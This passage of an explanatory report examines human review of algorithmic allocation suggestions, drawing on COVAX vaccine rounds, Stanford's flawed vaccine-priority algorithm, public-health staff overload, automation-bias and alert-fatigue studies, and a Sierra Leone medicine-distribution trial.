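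Donors sometimes gave COVAX only a few days to place doses, and the allocation team learned of a huge US-backed purchase of Pfizer vaccine at very short notice. Batches close to their expiry date can't be held until the next formal round, so the large amount of manual work doesn't mean that the algorithm was bad. But the manual changes made it harder for an outside group to follow what was happening.

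According to the evaluators, three of the 14 rounds had no formal review by the independent group. The first took place before the group existed. The seventh, with 85.6 million doses, departed significantly from the agreed method. In the eleventh, the manufacturer might confirm quantities very late, so the taskforce asked for validation on a "non-objection" basis, which meant that silence counted as consent. For those 25 million doses, a procedure that normally kept a human in the loop became close to review by exception.

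The group accepted most proposals and made only minor changes, such as asking for higher priority for countries with many people at high risk. In Sierra Leone, a similar level of agreement could have meant either careful checking or none. For COVAX there is some evidence that checking was limited, because people involved told the evaluators that the group was not always well enough informed to question the proposals rigorously. They blamed the complexity of the decisions and the group's limited meeting time, not a lack of effort by the taskforce.

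### Was it fair?

The biggest weakness was the proportional allocation rule, which ignored vaccine that countries had obtained elsewhere. A country with large purchases of its own had the same claim as one that relied entirely on COVAX. The taskforce began to count some donations in July 2021, but it did not count supply from all sources until September, when it reserved a round for countries with low vaccination rates. In October it split another 138 million doses, half for countries that had received little through COVAX and half for those with low coverage overall. Several people told the evaluators that COVAX should have abandoned strict proportionality sooner and more aggressively.

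Technical conditions affected fairness too. Pfizer required countries to pass a readiness check before they could receive its vaccine, which needed ultra-cold storage. In the March 2021 round, 65 of the 87 lower-income participants did not pass. COVAX allocated 539,370 doses to the United Kingdom, which already had a large supply of its own, and 100,620 to Pakistan. COVAX dropped the check in July.

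The evaluators still judged the overall result broadly equitable. The 83 poorest countries got more than 70% of the doses. Coverage from COVAX doses ranged from less than 10% of the population in eleven countries to 71% in Dominica. To see where the variation came from, the evaluators measured how far each channel departed from population shares, with zero meaning that doses matched those shares. Administrative adjustments scored 42%, formal rounds 24% and donations 19%. A departure could be deliberate and fair, as when COVAX favoured countries with few other doses. But the evaluators thought several adjustments were unlikely to have served equity, including one that offered 8 million doses with a short shelf life to five countries that could use them quickly, though some of those doses might otherwise have expired.

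No allocation could make up for the missing supply. After the independent group approved the first large round, an Indian export ban cut one part of it from 161 million doses to 30 million. COVAX aimed to distribute 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but distributed about 950 million, according to an interviewee in *Shared health governance, mutual collective accountability, and transparency in COVAX*. In WHO's *Achieving 70% COVID-19 Immunization Coverage by Mid-2022* (2021), the group complained that rich nations had largely bypassed COVAX and hoarded doses.

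In January 2022 supply exceeded demand for the first time, and the taskforce began to present allocations to the subsidised countries as offers that they could accept in whole or in part. The independent group then stopped validating each round. WHO's *Independent Allocation of Vaccines Group (IAVG)* explains that countries' own requests now determined how fast they received vaccine, so there was less to arbitrate. The group instead reviewed the overall pattern every quarter and advised on policy, and WHO left open the possibility that it would approve particular allocations again if supplies tightened. Reviews of the overall pattern would also have been useful in 2021, because they could have shown by spring that proportional shares were favouring countries with other sources of vaccine. Checking that each round followed the rule would not have revealed this.

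### Stanford Medicine

Stanford received its first doses on 17 December 2020 and hoped to begin vaccinating the next day, according to Stanford Health Care's *COVID-19 Vaccine Media Kit*. An algorithm had chosen the first 5,000 recipients. Only seven of them were residents, the doctors in training who do much of a hospital's front-line work. Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) reports that Stanford had about 1,300 residents and had asked them that week to volunteer for intensive care before an expected surge in COVID-19 cases. A random draw of 5,000 people from Stanford's workforce of some 35,000 would have included roughly 185 residents.

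The algorithm added up points to give each employee a score between 0 and 3.48, according to a hospital-confirmed slide in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*. Some points depended on age, some on state guidelines, and some on how common COVID-19 was among people in the same job and department. BigDATAwire (2020) noted that two of the job-based factors, "prevalence" and "percent positive", looked oddly alike. If they measured much the same thing, the formula partly counted it twice.

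Residents scored poorly for two reasons. The age points went to people younger than 25 or older than 65, and most residents are in between. Residents also had no assigned location in the data because they move from unit to unit during their training. Chief resident Alisha Tolani explained in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine passes over front-line residents, fellows in initial vaccine allocation* that without a location they got no priority for where they worked. Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020) also reports, from an email to residents, that a missing location meant zero points.

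Suppose a formula gives a nurse on a COVID-19 ward 1 point for location and an accountant in a quiet office 0.1. A resident who spends the month on the same ward as the nurse, but has no unit on file, gets 0 and ranks below the accountant, because the formula treats an unknown location as no risk. Ziad Obermeyer, a Berkeley researcher who had found racial bias in another medical algorithm, told Government Technology that the problems at Stanford came from "asking the algorithm to answer the wrong question". The hospital wanted to know who was likely to catch the virus from patients, but the formula could use only what was in the personnel records.

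Managers may have known about the problem before they released the list. In a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2020), residents said they understood that someone had identified the error on Tuesday and that the hospital had decided not to revise the plan. They also said the list included senior faculty who had worked from home since March. Palo Alto Online also reports an allegation that the hospital's vaccine task force left the list unchanged when residents contacted it.

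The hospital apologised, but its public statements left these allegations largely unanswered. Its chief medical officer, Niraj Sehgal, wrote that the apparent low priority for residents "was not the intent at all", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stanford ‘neglecting its front-line workers’ in COVID-19 vaccine rollout, doctors say* (2020). Stanford did not respond when reporters asked whether the algorithm was flawed. The claim that managers knew by Tuesday comes only from the residents, who were not part of the managers' discussions.

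If they were right, the hospital had two days before its doses arrived and could easily have redone the list. Unlike the states, it had no vaccine in transit and no federal deadline. Sehgal expected more doses the following week, so managers may have thought a short delay was acceptable, though the residents were caring for COVID-19 patients in the meantime.

After the residents protested, Stanford dropped the algorithm and gave more of the vaccine to front-line residents and fellows. Providence Health, a hospital chain with more than 200,000 employees and contractors in seven states, had avoided the problem by asking people about their roles and work locations before it scored them. According to the Times article, Providence's rollout was smoother.

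### Information, time and authority

The people who could have noticed each error were in very different positions to stop it.

| Who could notice | Information | Time | Authority to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State planners, December 2020 | Saw the projections but not that they were provisional | Found out when they placed their orders | Over destinations only |
| COVAX's independent group | Not always enough to question a proposal | Often two meetings, sometimes no formal review | Yes, for the rounds it reviewed |
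| Stanford's residents | Knew who was treating patients | A few days at most | None |
| Stanford's managers, by the residents' account | Knew of the error by Tuesday | Two days before the doses arrived | Yes |
| Oklahoma's officials | Knew that nursing homes needed fewer doses | Enough to move the surplus | Yes |

Oklahoma's officials had all three and fixed the error, although the only evidence for this is one sentence in a news article. In the December shortfall, Perna approved both the forecasts and the allocations, but the state staff who were booking clinics based on the forecasts lacked the information they needed. Another reviewer in each state would not have helped. A clear label on every provisional figure probably would have, and it would have taken almost no effort. COVAX, by contrast, gave its independent group substantial formal authority but too little time and explanation to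 use it well.

According to the residents, Stanford's managers had the information, time and authority to fix the list but released it anyway. If so, an organisation also needs a reason to act, such as a rule that no list goes out while a known error is unresolved. One disputed letter is weak evidence for this, however. All three programmes also drew attention partly because something went wrong, and reporters have less reason to write about an error that someone quietly fixes.

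An official who checked each entry against the rules could have missed all of these errors. Minnesota's 33,150 doses were the right share of that week's supply, Pakistan's 100,620 doses followed from the conditions the taskforce had to apply, and a resident with zero location points had the score that the formula prescribed. To find the errors, the official would have had to compare the national total with the forecast, look up what vaccine each country already had, or count how many residents were among the 5,000.

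## What does overload do to the people who review suggestions?

Catching the errors in the COVID-19 programmes would have required officials to compare figures from several places, and many had little time to do so. For *Symptoms of Mental Health Conditions and Suicidal Ideation* (2022), Koné, Horter and colleagues surveyed 26,069 state, local, tribal and territorial public-health workers in the United States in March 2022. Among those who gave their hours, 43% worked 41 to 60 hours a week and another 6% worked more. Two-thirds felt overwhelmed by their workload or by combining it with family life, and a quarter could not take time off. Of those working more than 60 hours, 46% had symptoms of post-traumatic stress, compared with 22% of those working 40 or fewer. Professional associations and supervisors distributed the survey by email, so respondents may have been more or less strained than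 their colleagues.

Burnout, meaning exhaustion from prolonged stress at work, appeared early and has lasted. *Public Health Workforce Burnout in the COVID-19 Response in the U.S.* (Stone, Kintziger and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 225 public-health workers in August and September 2020 and found that 66% reported burnout. That was a small group of volunteers, but PH WINS, a much larger survey of state and local health departments, also found that burnout was common. More than 70% of its 56,595 respondents in late 2024 and early 2025 had at least one symptom, and the response rate was 37%, according to PH WINS's *Behind the Numbers*. In March 2026, 4,827 of the same people answered a follow-up, the de Beaumont Foundation's *PH WINS Pulse Check* (2026). Of these, 35% said their burnout had got worse, and one in four planned to leave within a year. Yet 81% were at least as satisfied with their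 jobs as before.

Many posts are also empty. Jorgenson and Naiman-Sessions, in *What Should Workforce and HR Leaders Know?*, put the average vacancy rate at state health agencies at 11.4% in 2022, double the 2016 rate, though some of those posts may have been new and not yet filled. According to *A review of recruitment and retention strategies in U.S. local health departments*, government public-health agencies had already lost over 38,000 full-time posts between the 2008 recession and 2019, and would need about 80,000 more to provide adequate services nationwide.

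Turnover has been high among the people who approve vaccine orders. The Week's *Why health experts are concerned about high turnover rate* reports that 24 of the 64 US immunisation managers left after COVID-19 took hold, compared with about 10 in a normal year. Claire Hannan, who runs their association, said in the American Medical Association's *Claire Hannan, MPH, on role of immunization managers during pandemic* that 32 of the 64 were new since 2019. The Association of Immunization Managers (2026) reports that another 21 programmes have changed manager since January 2025. In the Association of Immunization Managers' *2025 AIM Annual Survey Aggregate Results* (2026), programmes had between 2 and 114 people in the posts surveyed, with a median of 22.

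Two outbreaks in 2026 have tested agencies after further staffing cuts. The CDC had about 27% fewer staff than in fiscal 2024 when it asked employees to volunteer for the response to one of the worst Ebola outbreaks on record, according to Federal News Network's *CDC's Ebola fight contends with staffing cuts and low employee morale* (2026). That summer the United States had more than 15,700 confirmed cases of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection linked mostly to imported lettuce. In NPR's *Record cyclosporiasis outbreak tests the response of a 'weakened' health system* (2026), a consultant to local health departments in West Virginia said officials could not keep up with the interviews needed to trace the outbreak. Kentucky's food-safety staff was down 30% to 50%, but Ohio's health department said staffing cuts had not affected its response.

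None of these surveys counted how many suggestions an official had to review, or how many errors got through. Long hours and empty posts make hurried review likely, but most of the evidence on what hurried reviewers do comes from other fields.

### Six hundred suggestions in ten hours

Suppose an official receives 600 suggested deliveries in a ten-hour day, and 30 of them are wrong. If the official does nothing else, there is one minute for each suggestion. A proper check might mean opening the stock record, looking up recent deliveries and ringing the clinic. If that takes six minutes, the official has time to check 100 suggestions. A random 100 will contain about 5 of the 30 errors, usually between 3 and 7, which leaves about 25 errors among the 500 unchecked suggestions.

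With a human in the loop, the official must either sign those 500 unchecked or leave 500 places waiting. Checking the whole list would take 60 hours, or a day's work for six officials. Six is more than a quarter of the people who hold the surveyed posts in the median immunisation programme. The smallest programme has only two, who would need three days, and by then much of the stock data would be out of date.

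An official who skims all 600 suggestions, spending a minute on each, will find more errors than one who checks 100 properly if skimming catches more than one error in six. At a catch rate of 30%, skimming finds 9 of the 30 errors. But a hurried official will also change some of the 570 correct suggestions, and wrongly changing just 2% of them would spoil about 11 deliveries, more than the 9 repaired.

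The approval record would show little of this, because an official who caught every error and changed nothing else would still accept 95% of the suggestions, while one who approved the whole list without reading it would accept 100%.

Under this kind of pressure, people can fail in several distinct ways, which arise under different conditions.

| What happens | Conditions that favour it | How a wrong suggestion gets through, or a right one is lost |
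|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The advice looks authoritative and is hard to verify | The official gives it more weight than better evidence |
| Complacency | The system is usually right and other work competes for attention | The official doesn't look closely enough to notice |
| Alert fatigue | Warnings are numerous, repeated or irrelevant | The official dismisses the warning that would have exposed it |
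| Settling for the first acceptable option | A deadline is near and nothing looks obviously wrong | The official stops looking once the quantity seems plausible |
| Abandonment | The tool costs more work than it saves | The official ignores the good suggestions along with the bad |

### Advice against the clock

Automation bias can lead an official to adopt a wrong suggestion or to miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) wrote the standard account, in which people trust the machine instead of actively searching for information. A shortage of time seems likely to make this worse.

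Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested that idea on 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, a routine task that helps determine whether a genetic test on the sample will be reliable. They first worked alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI estimate beside each one. The estimates came from a real detection model that was highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest. In both rounds, the experts judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown.

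The researchers counted a case of automation bias when an expert who had been on the correct side of a 25% threshold switched to the wrong side to match the AI. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%. The rate was the same with and without the time pressure of a countdown, at 19 cases in 280 estimates each. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%.

The rate when the AI was wrong must have been higher than 7%, because that figure's denominator includes images on which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. But some experts would probably have changed their minds on a second viewing anyway, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI. The experts also switched from a wrong answer to a right one 29 times with the AI's help. Judged on the threshold alone, following the AI did slightly more harm than good, although the experts' estimates were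 closer to the truth on average.

When experts did make a bad switch, they missed by an average of 28 percentage points under the countdown and 19 without it. With 19 cases in each group and errors that varied widely, this gap could easily be chance. There is firmer evidence that time pressure made the experts lean harder on the AI. The researchers measured reliance as

$$R = \frac{|F - I|}{|F - A| + |F - I|},$$

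where $I$ is the expert's estimate made alone, $A$ is the AI's advice and $F$ is the final answer. A score of 0 means that the expert ignored the advice, and 1 that the expert adopted it completely. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

An official who would have sent 200 courses of medicine, but sees a suggestion of 400, would send 296 without time pressure and 308 with it. Seeing the suggestion accounts for 96 of the 108 extra courses, and time pressure accounts for the other 12. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for this pull towards a number someone has already seen. If officials respond as the pathologists did, most of the effect would remain even if they had a longer day.

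Other research on time pressure has had mixed results. In the literature that Rosbach and colleagues review, Rice and colleagues (2008) found that people depended more on automation when rushed, while Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that they depended on it less. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found that people predicting students' performance were less able to move away from an AI's figure when time was short, but a study of consumers' price judgments found no such effect. This may be partly because advice takes time to read. Consulting the software slows down someone who could answer at a glance, but copying its answer saves time on a problem that would take an hour to work out, and allocation is much closer to that kind of problem.

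### When more reliance is the right response

Leaning on the software isn't necessarily a mistake. If an official's estimate and the system's are both unbiased, and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination gives the system's figure a weight of

$$w = \frac{\sigma_o^2}{\sigma_o^2 + \sigma_s^2},$$

where $\sigma_o$ and $\sigma_s$ are the typical sizes of the official's and the system's errors. If both are typically off by 100 courses, the official should meet the system halfway. If haste pushes the official's typical error up to 150, the best weight rises to 0.69. An official who relied on the system no more than before would then be making a mistake.

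The pathologists' results fit this reasoning. When they worked alone, their average error was 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With AI, it was 11.7 without the countdown and 12.2 with it. The AI reduced error by about 1.8 points without the countdown and 3.1 with it, but the difference between these reductions was not statistically significant. The pathologists' average reliance of about 0.5 was close to what Rosbach and colleagues, citing earlier work, describe as a generally rational use of independent advice. People typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice they are given.

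However, officials and models may not make independent errors. If a clinic's consumption records are too low because it ran out of stock, a pharmacist reading those records and a model trained on them will both underestimate its need, so their agreement adds no evidence that the estimate is right.

The formula also deals with average accuracy, while the official in the example has to find 30 particular errors. An official who replaced suggestions that were right 95% of the time with quick estimates that were right 90% of the time would make the list worse. The official needs to rely on the system less when it is wrong. The pathologists did this to some extent, since poor advice influenced them less than good advice did, but it still influenced them. A pooled analysis by Lyell and Coiera (2017) found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the likelihood of a wrong judgment by 26%.

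Rosbach and colleagues divided the experts into four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15, and found that reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 with each step up, or about 0.18 from the bottom band to the top. Confidence was a poor guide to how much experts relied on the AI. Those who were surer of their unaided estimates relied on it slightly less, but those who felt surer while using it relied on it more, and the AI raised confidence overall. An official may therefore feel certain about a list only because the software gave definite answers.

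This makes the turnover among immunisation managers more worrying, if experience has a similar effect in public health as in pathology. The survey by Stone and colleagues suggests that strain also falls heavily on experienced people. Workers with 10 to 14 years in public health were 4.3 times as likely to report severe burnout as those in their first year, though the sample was so small that the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 17.

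### Attention somewhere else

The pathologists had one image in front of them and nothing else to do. An official reviewing allocations also has to attend meetings and answer calls from clinics asking where their deliveries are. If these tasks take four of the ten hours, the official has time to check 60 suggestions instead of 100 and can expect to catch 3 errors instead of 5.

Besides losing hours, reviewers can become complacent, which means they stop monitoring a system closely because it seems to be working and other tasks seem more urgent. The official in the example would have good reason to think both. After 20 proper checks, which take two hours, there is about a one in three chance of having found no errors. If a clinic then calls about a missing delivery, answering it would reasonably seem more urgent than spending six minutes on the 21st suggestion.

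Human-factors researchers mostly associate over-reliance on automation with this kind of multitasking. But they have also seen it in people doing a single task, and one likely reason is that some outputs are hard to verify. Health department staff face both multitasking and outputs that are hard to verify, since the records needed to check a quantity may be in three different systems.

Settling for the first acceptable option can look like trust in the software, but it doesn't require any. An official with an hour left may treat a colleague's handwritten draft the same way, signing it once nothing looks wrong. The habit often does little harm, as with the best of the simple dispatch rules in Gralla's relief exercise, but it does more harm when the first option rests on bad data.

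Experienced crisis practitioners made a mistake of this kind in an exploratory three-stage experiment on epidemic response. Analysts worked with biased data about the outbreak. Even when they noticed the bias, they didn't correct it properly, because they put speed ahead of fixing the data. Decision-makers then acted on the analysts' reports, and the faulty conclusions persisted because people tend to favour evidence that fits their existing view. An official at the end of such a chain could check every quantity against the report and find no discrepancy, even though the underlying data were biased.

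### Too many warnings

Allocation software may also attach warnings to its suggestions, for example that a clinic has not reported its stock or that an order exceeds the clinic's storage. These warnings help only if officials still read them late in the day. Most evidence on whether people keep reading warnings comes from hospitals and clinics, where software prompts staff about drug interactions, overdue tests and vaccinations.

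In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care and accepted about a fifth of them. They wanted to know whether alert fatigue came from overload, in which people can't sort the useful alerts from the rest, or from desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect as it becomes familiar.

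The study found evidence of overload. Clinicians' likelihood of accepting a given reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. Suppose a clinician who sees three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. At that rate of decline, a clinician who sees four would accept 14%, or 0.56 per visit, and one who sees five would accept just under 10%, or 0.49. Adding reminders beyond about three, roughly the median in the study, would not have increased the number that clinicians accepted.

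About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. A vaccine system that flags the same clinic for late reporting every Thursday could similarly make reviewers less likely to accept its flags.

These are comparisons between clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have had more complicated patients. Clinicians who received more drug alerts also accepted more of their reminders, which too many interruptions alone would not explain. They accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, but overriding such alerts is often justified.

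The total amount of work made no measurable difference. This is evidence against the idea that being busy causes alert fatigue, but it is weak evidence about emergencies, because Ancker and colleagues measured workload by the number of patients and visits in a year. An annual total would hide a terrible week, and a part-time clinician who was rushed at every visit would have counted as having a light load.

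The study found no sign of desensitisation either. Six new reminders, tracked among 46 clinicians, didn't lose their effect over time. But in an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. An influential earlier review found no relationship between the number of alerts and the percentage that clinicians overrode.

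More recent evidence suggests a link but comes from weaker study designs. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that, in UK hospitals, nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them and felt less vigilant than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on nurses' own reports, collected at a single point in time, so busy wards could explain both the alerts and the overrides.

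Whether overload raises or lowers compliance depends largely on which response takes the least effort. A doctor tired of clinic reminders can close the window without placing the order, whereas an official tired of reviewing a list of suggested allocations can finish quickly by approving it, and the doses ship. The same fatigue would therefore lower compliance in the clinic and raise it in the health department, so a low acceptance rate in hospitals is no reason to expect officials to be sceptical.

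### Giving up on the tool

People may also stop using software that makes their work harder, as when some states used their own systems or spreadsheets instead of Tiberius. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from devices that track patients' vital signs. The alerts' effects were mainly negative in 30 studies, positive in 14 and mixed in 4. Frequent false alarms interrupted nurses, who began to ignore them. In some hospitals, staff disabled or avoided the alarms because earlier ones had worn them out.

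In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, participants said they quickly dismissed alerts that came at the wrong moment, such as when they had opened a patient's record for another purpose. Some felt little fatigue from useless alerts. "We don’t rely on those alerts, so there’s no fatigue involved there," one explained. A manager who surveyed them about fatigue might conclude that the system was working well.

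An official who abandons the system avoids its errors but also loses its correct suggestions. In the 600-delivery example, someone who already lacked the time to check the quantities would have to recalculate by hand the 570 that were right. If the system is poor, abandoning it may still be the better choice. The danger is greatest when officials stop using the system but the written procedure still relies on it, because their superiors will believe that two safeguards are in place when there is only one.

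### Agreeing with what one already thinks

Which suggestions officials question depends on their opinions about which places need help, as well as on how attentive they are. *'Just like I thought'* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts where crime will occur. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional judgment, rather than accepting them blindly.

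Selective agreement helps catch some errors. A district pharmacist who knows that a clinic serves 2,000 people will object if the software treats it as serving 200. But it also lets through errors that match the official's expectations and blocks corrections that don't. If a remote clinic has always received 50 courses because its records hide the patients it turned away, a suggestion of 50 will look right and a better suggestion of 200 will look like a mistake. Overload probably strengthens this pattern, since an official with time for only 100 checks is likely to use them on the suggestions that look odd.

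The expectations may also be prejudices. Researchers have asked participants to judge a teacher's performance using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Participants followed an algorithm no more readily than a human expert, which is evidence against automation bias in its usual form. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from software or a person. It is uncertain whether officials would do the same when allocating vaccine, because deciding a neighbourhood's share of doses is different from judging a named individual. If they did, they might readily accept a low allocation for a stigmatised district while questioning the same figure elsewhere.

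### From the clinic to the health department

People who work in emergencies may well resist these effects better than most. *The influence of cognitive bias on crisis decision making* (2022) compared crisis experts with members of the public affected by a crisis and with paid online workers. The experts were the least biased group, but anchoring and the wording of a problem still affected them significantly, and they still tended to overlook their own biases. Only 21 experts took part, so the size of their advantage is uncertain, but the result suggests that experience does not make people immune to bias.

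The pathology experiment seems to understate the problem for officials. The pathologists had made their own estimates two weeks earlier, whereas an official usually sees the suggested quantity before forming a view, and may never form one. The pathologists also had a fixed task and a picture that contained the answer, while an official often has to look for missing information, and in an outbreak last week's records may already be wrong. Rosbach and colleagues note that time pressure in real pathology comes from the number of cases, not a countdown. The same is true of allocation, and an experiment with 20 images can't show what happens to someone's attention by the 400th item.

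Other differences favour the official. A district pharmacist can ring the clinic, and a colleague may spot what the first reviewer missed, whereas a pathologist with ten seconds can't ask anyone for help. The quantities also have to add up, so someone who notices that one district's total has doubled can find many errors with a single check, provided the 30 errors share a cause. In the example, a random sample of 100 catches only about 5 of them. But if all 30 came from one district's faulty upload, finding any one could lead to the rest, and the sample would have less than a 1% chance of missing them all.

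## Do officials' overrides make allocations better or worse?

An official who goes looking for errors will also change some suggestions that were right. Whether overriding improves the allocation depends on how often each happens and how much it matters. Suppose a share $e$ of the suggestions is wrong, and the official overrides a share $h$ of the wrong ones and a share $f$ of the right ones. If a correction gains $G$ on average and a mistaken change loses $L$, overriding helps when

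$$e\,h\,G > (1-e)\,f\,L.$$

In the example of 600 deliveries with 30 errors, $e$ is 0.05. An official who overrides 60% of the wrong suggestions and 10% of the right ones fixes 18 deliveries and spoils 57. If each correction does as much good as each mistaken change does harm, approving the list unread would have been better. For the overrides to do no net harm, an official who fixes 18 errors could change at most 18 of the 570 correct suggestions, which puts $f$ at about 3.2%.

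This official is six times as likely to change a wrong suggestion as a right one. But right suggestions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so with equal stakes the official would have to be 19 times as likely to change a wrong one for the overrides to break even. Being more suspicious wouldn't achieve that, because suspicion tends to raise both the chance of changing a wrong suggestion ($h$) and the chance of changing a right one ($f$). Better information could raise $h$ without raising $f$.

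Whether overriding helps also depends on how often the system is wrong. An official with this six-to-one ratio fixes as many deliveries as they spoil when one suggestion in seven, or about 14%, is wrong. If an outbreak made the records so outdated that 20% of the suggestions were wrong, the same official would fix 72 deliveries and spoil 48. Overriding that does harm in a quiet quarter could therefore help in an emergency.

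### Small changes and large ones

The gains and losses from overrides are often unequal in size. For example, two clinics might share 400 courses of a medicine, with each equally likely to need any number from 100 to 300. The best split is 200 each, which leaves an expected shortfall of 50 courses. Moving 10 courses from one clinic to the other raises the expected shortfall to 50.5, and moving 50 raises it to 62.5. Moving five times as many courses does 25 times as much harm, because near the best split a course is almost equally likely to be needed at either clinic.

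Suppose the 57 mistaken changes each moved 10 courses in this way, while the 18 corrections each undid an error of 50 courses. The mistakes would lose about 29 courses and the corrections would gain 225, so the official would have done much more good than harm. If the mistaken changes also moved 50 courses each, they would lose about 713, and the official would have done better to leave the list alone. The number of overrides is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the official helped.

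Since the stock is fixed, an override that helps one clinic takes courses from another. A district pharmacist can see the clinic that gains but often not the one that loses, which may be in another district. An override can therefore look successful to everyone who hears about it even if it increases total unmet demand.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) similarly divides the value of a system's advice into the result if people followed every recommendation and the gain or loss from their deviations. In its online experiment, where people made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions, the best-performing algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when they were uncertain. A field trial usually measures the combined effect of the recommendations and the deviations, as the trial in Sierra Leone did.

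### The Sierra Leone trial

Sierra Leone's medical supplies agency distributes free medicines and supplies for pregnant women and young children once a quarter. From the third quarter of 2022, it calculated quantities with a spreadsheet that forecast each facility's demand from its average over the previous three months. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* reports that district pharmacists often made large manual adjustments because they thought the estimates did not match facilities' needs. Agency officials said about 42% of facilities' requests went unfulfilled.

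The pharmacists had good reason to distrust the spreadsheet. When its developers tested the new system on past data, it left 98% less unmet demand than the spreadsheet and 27% less than a plain split by population, so the spreadsheet did far worse than the population split. This means $e$ in the override condition was probably high, which is when adjustments have the best chance of helping. But the test doesn't show whether the pharmacists' adjustments did help.

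The government randomly chose 5 of the 16 districts to use the new system for the second quarter of 2023. It first allocated stock to the 11 control districts in the usual way, then used the system to divide the remainder among facilities in the 5 treated districts. The system therefore could not raise consumption by taking stock from the control districts. The trial covered 36 products, with 312 facilities in the treated districts and 746 in the control districts.

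Facilities don't record unmet demand, so the developers measured consumption, the quantity of medicine that facilities gave to patients. Total demand is consumption plus unmet demand, so if the system doesn't change total demand, any rise in consumption means an equal fall in unmet demand. This reasoning fails if well-stocked facilities hand out medicine to people who don't need it. The developers found no sign of that in the monthly records, though they lacked data on individual patients.

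A simple before-and-after comparison could easily mislead with only five treated districts, so the developers compared the treated facilities with a weighted mix of control facilities. They chose the weights so that the two groups followed similar trends before the trial. They estimated that consumption in the treated districts was 19% higher than it would otherwise have been.

Other methods gave similar results. A standard comparison of changes in the two groups gave 21%, as did a comparison of facilities near district borders. A comparison with products that the agency still allocated by its old methods gave 18%. Facilities that had previously run out of a product gained 32%. Large facilities gained 36%, while the estimated gain at small health posts was 10% and could have been due to chance.

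The main estimate is still imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly 4% to 34%. The true uncertainty may be wider, because the calculation treats facilities as the units, while the government assigned whole districts. A local event such as a bad malaria season could affect every facility in a district. The trend before the change also had to be estimated from only three quarters, because allocation before the spreadsheet had been too inconsistent to use.

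Even so, this is unusually good evidence that a suggestion system can improve supply while officials keep the power to override it. Running the system nationwide costs only $30 a month in server fees.

### What the trial shows about overrides

The trial compared a new system that officials rarely changed with an old spreadsheet that they often changed. The 19% gain could have come entirely from better suggestions. The trial doesn't show whether the allocations would have been better or worse if officials had been unable to change the new system's output.

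To measure compliance, the developers compared the suggested quantities with pharmacists' allocation documents and delivery invoices. They scaled the quantities and averaged the absolute differences for each district. The average difference was zero in Tonkolili, 0.028 in Falaba, 0.039 in Karene, 0.073 in Kono and 0.109 in Pujehun. Five districts with so little variation are too few to tell whether those that overrode more did worse. The government also did not assign some districts to override more than others, so any pattern could have had another cause.

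Many of the gaps may not have been overrides, since a quantity could differ from the suggestion because some supplies missed a delivery rather than because a pharmacist changed it based on what they knew. The developers attribute the lower compliance in Kono and Pujehun to logistical and communication problems, and the delivery dates fit that explanation. Falaba and Tonkolili finished their deliveries by mid-July, but a presidential election delayed deliveries in the other three districts until the end of the month, and those three had the largest gaps.

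Planners deliberately adjusted some quantities when the system's data lagged behind events or when they wanted to hold more safety stock of certain items. An average of absolute differences combines these changes with the delivery problems, and it doesn't show whether a facility got more or less than the system suggested.

One result looks like direct evidence against overriding. The developers estimate that consumption rose by 37% among "compliers", almost twice the main figure, and they take this to suggest that following the system was generally beneficial. They used the random choice of districts as an instrument, a factor that changed how closely allocations followed the system but should not have affected consumption in any other way. They then divided the effect of being chosen on consumption by the resulting change in compliance to estimate the effect of full compliance.

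Being chosen raised compliance by 0.887 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing by 0.887 increases an effect by only about 13%, which would turn 19% into roughly 21%. The rest of the gap seems to come from converting the estimates into percentages. Before conversion, they were almost identical, at 0.116 standard deviations of consumption for the main result and 0.115 for compliers.

The developers calculated the percentage effect for compliers by converting the effect for each product separately and taking a simple average. This gives salbutamol inhalers, whose monthly use varied by nearly ten times its mean, the same weight as paracetamol, whose use varied by little more than its mean. The same conversion would also turn the main estimate into about 37%, so the difference between 19% and 37% doesn't show how much harm overriding does.

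Even a correctly scaled figure would compare following the new system with using the old spreadsheet, because facilities in the control districts had no suggestions to follow. To measure the effect of overrides, researchers would have to compare them with the new system's own suggestions. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of software that helps college advisers, proposes randomly assigning advisers to students within the group that uses the tool, which could help separate the effect of human discretion from that of the software.

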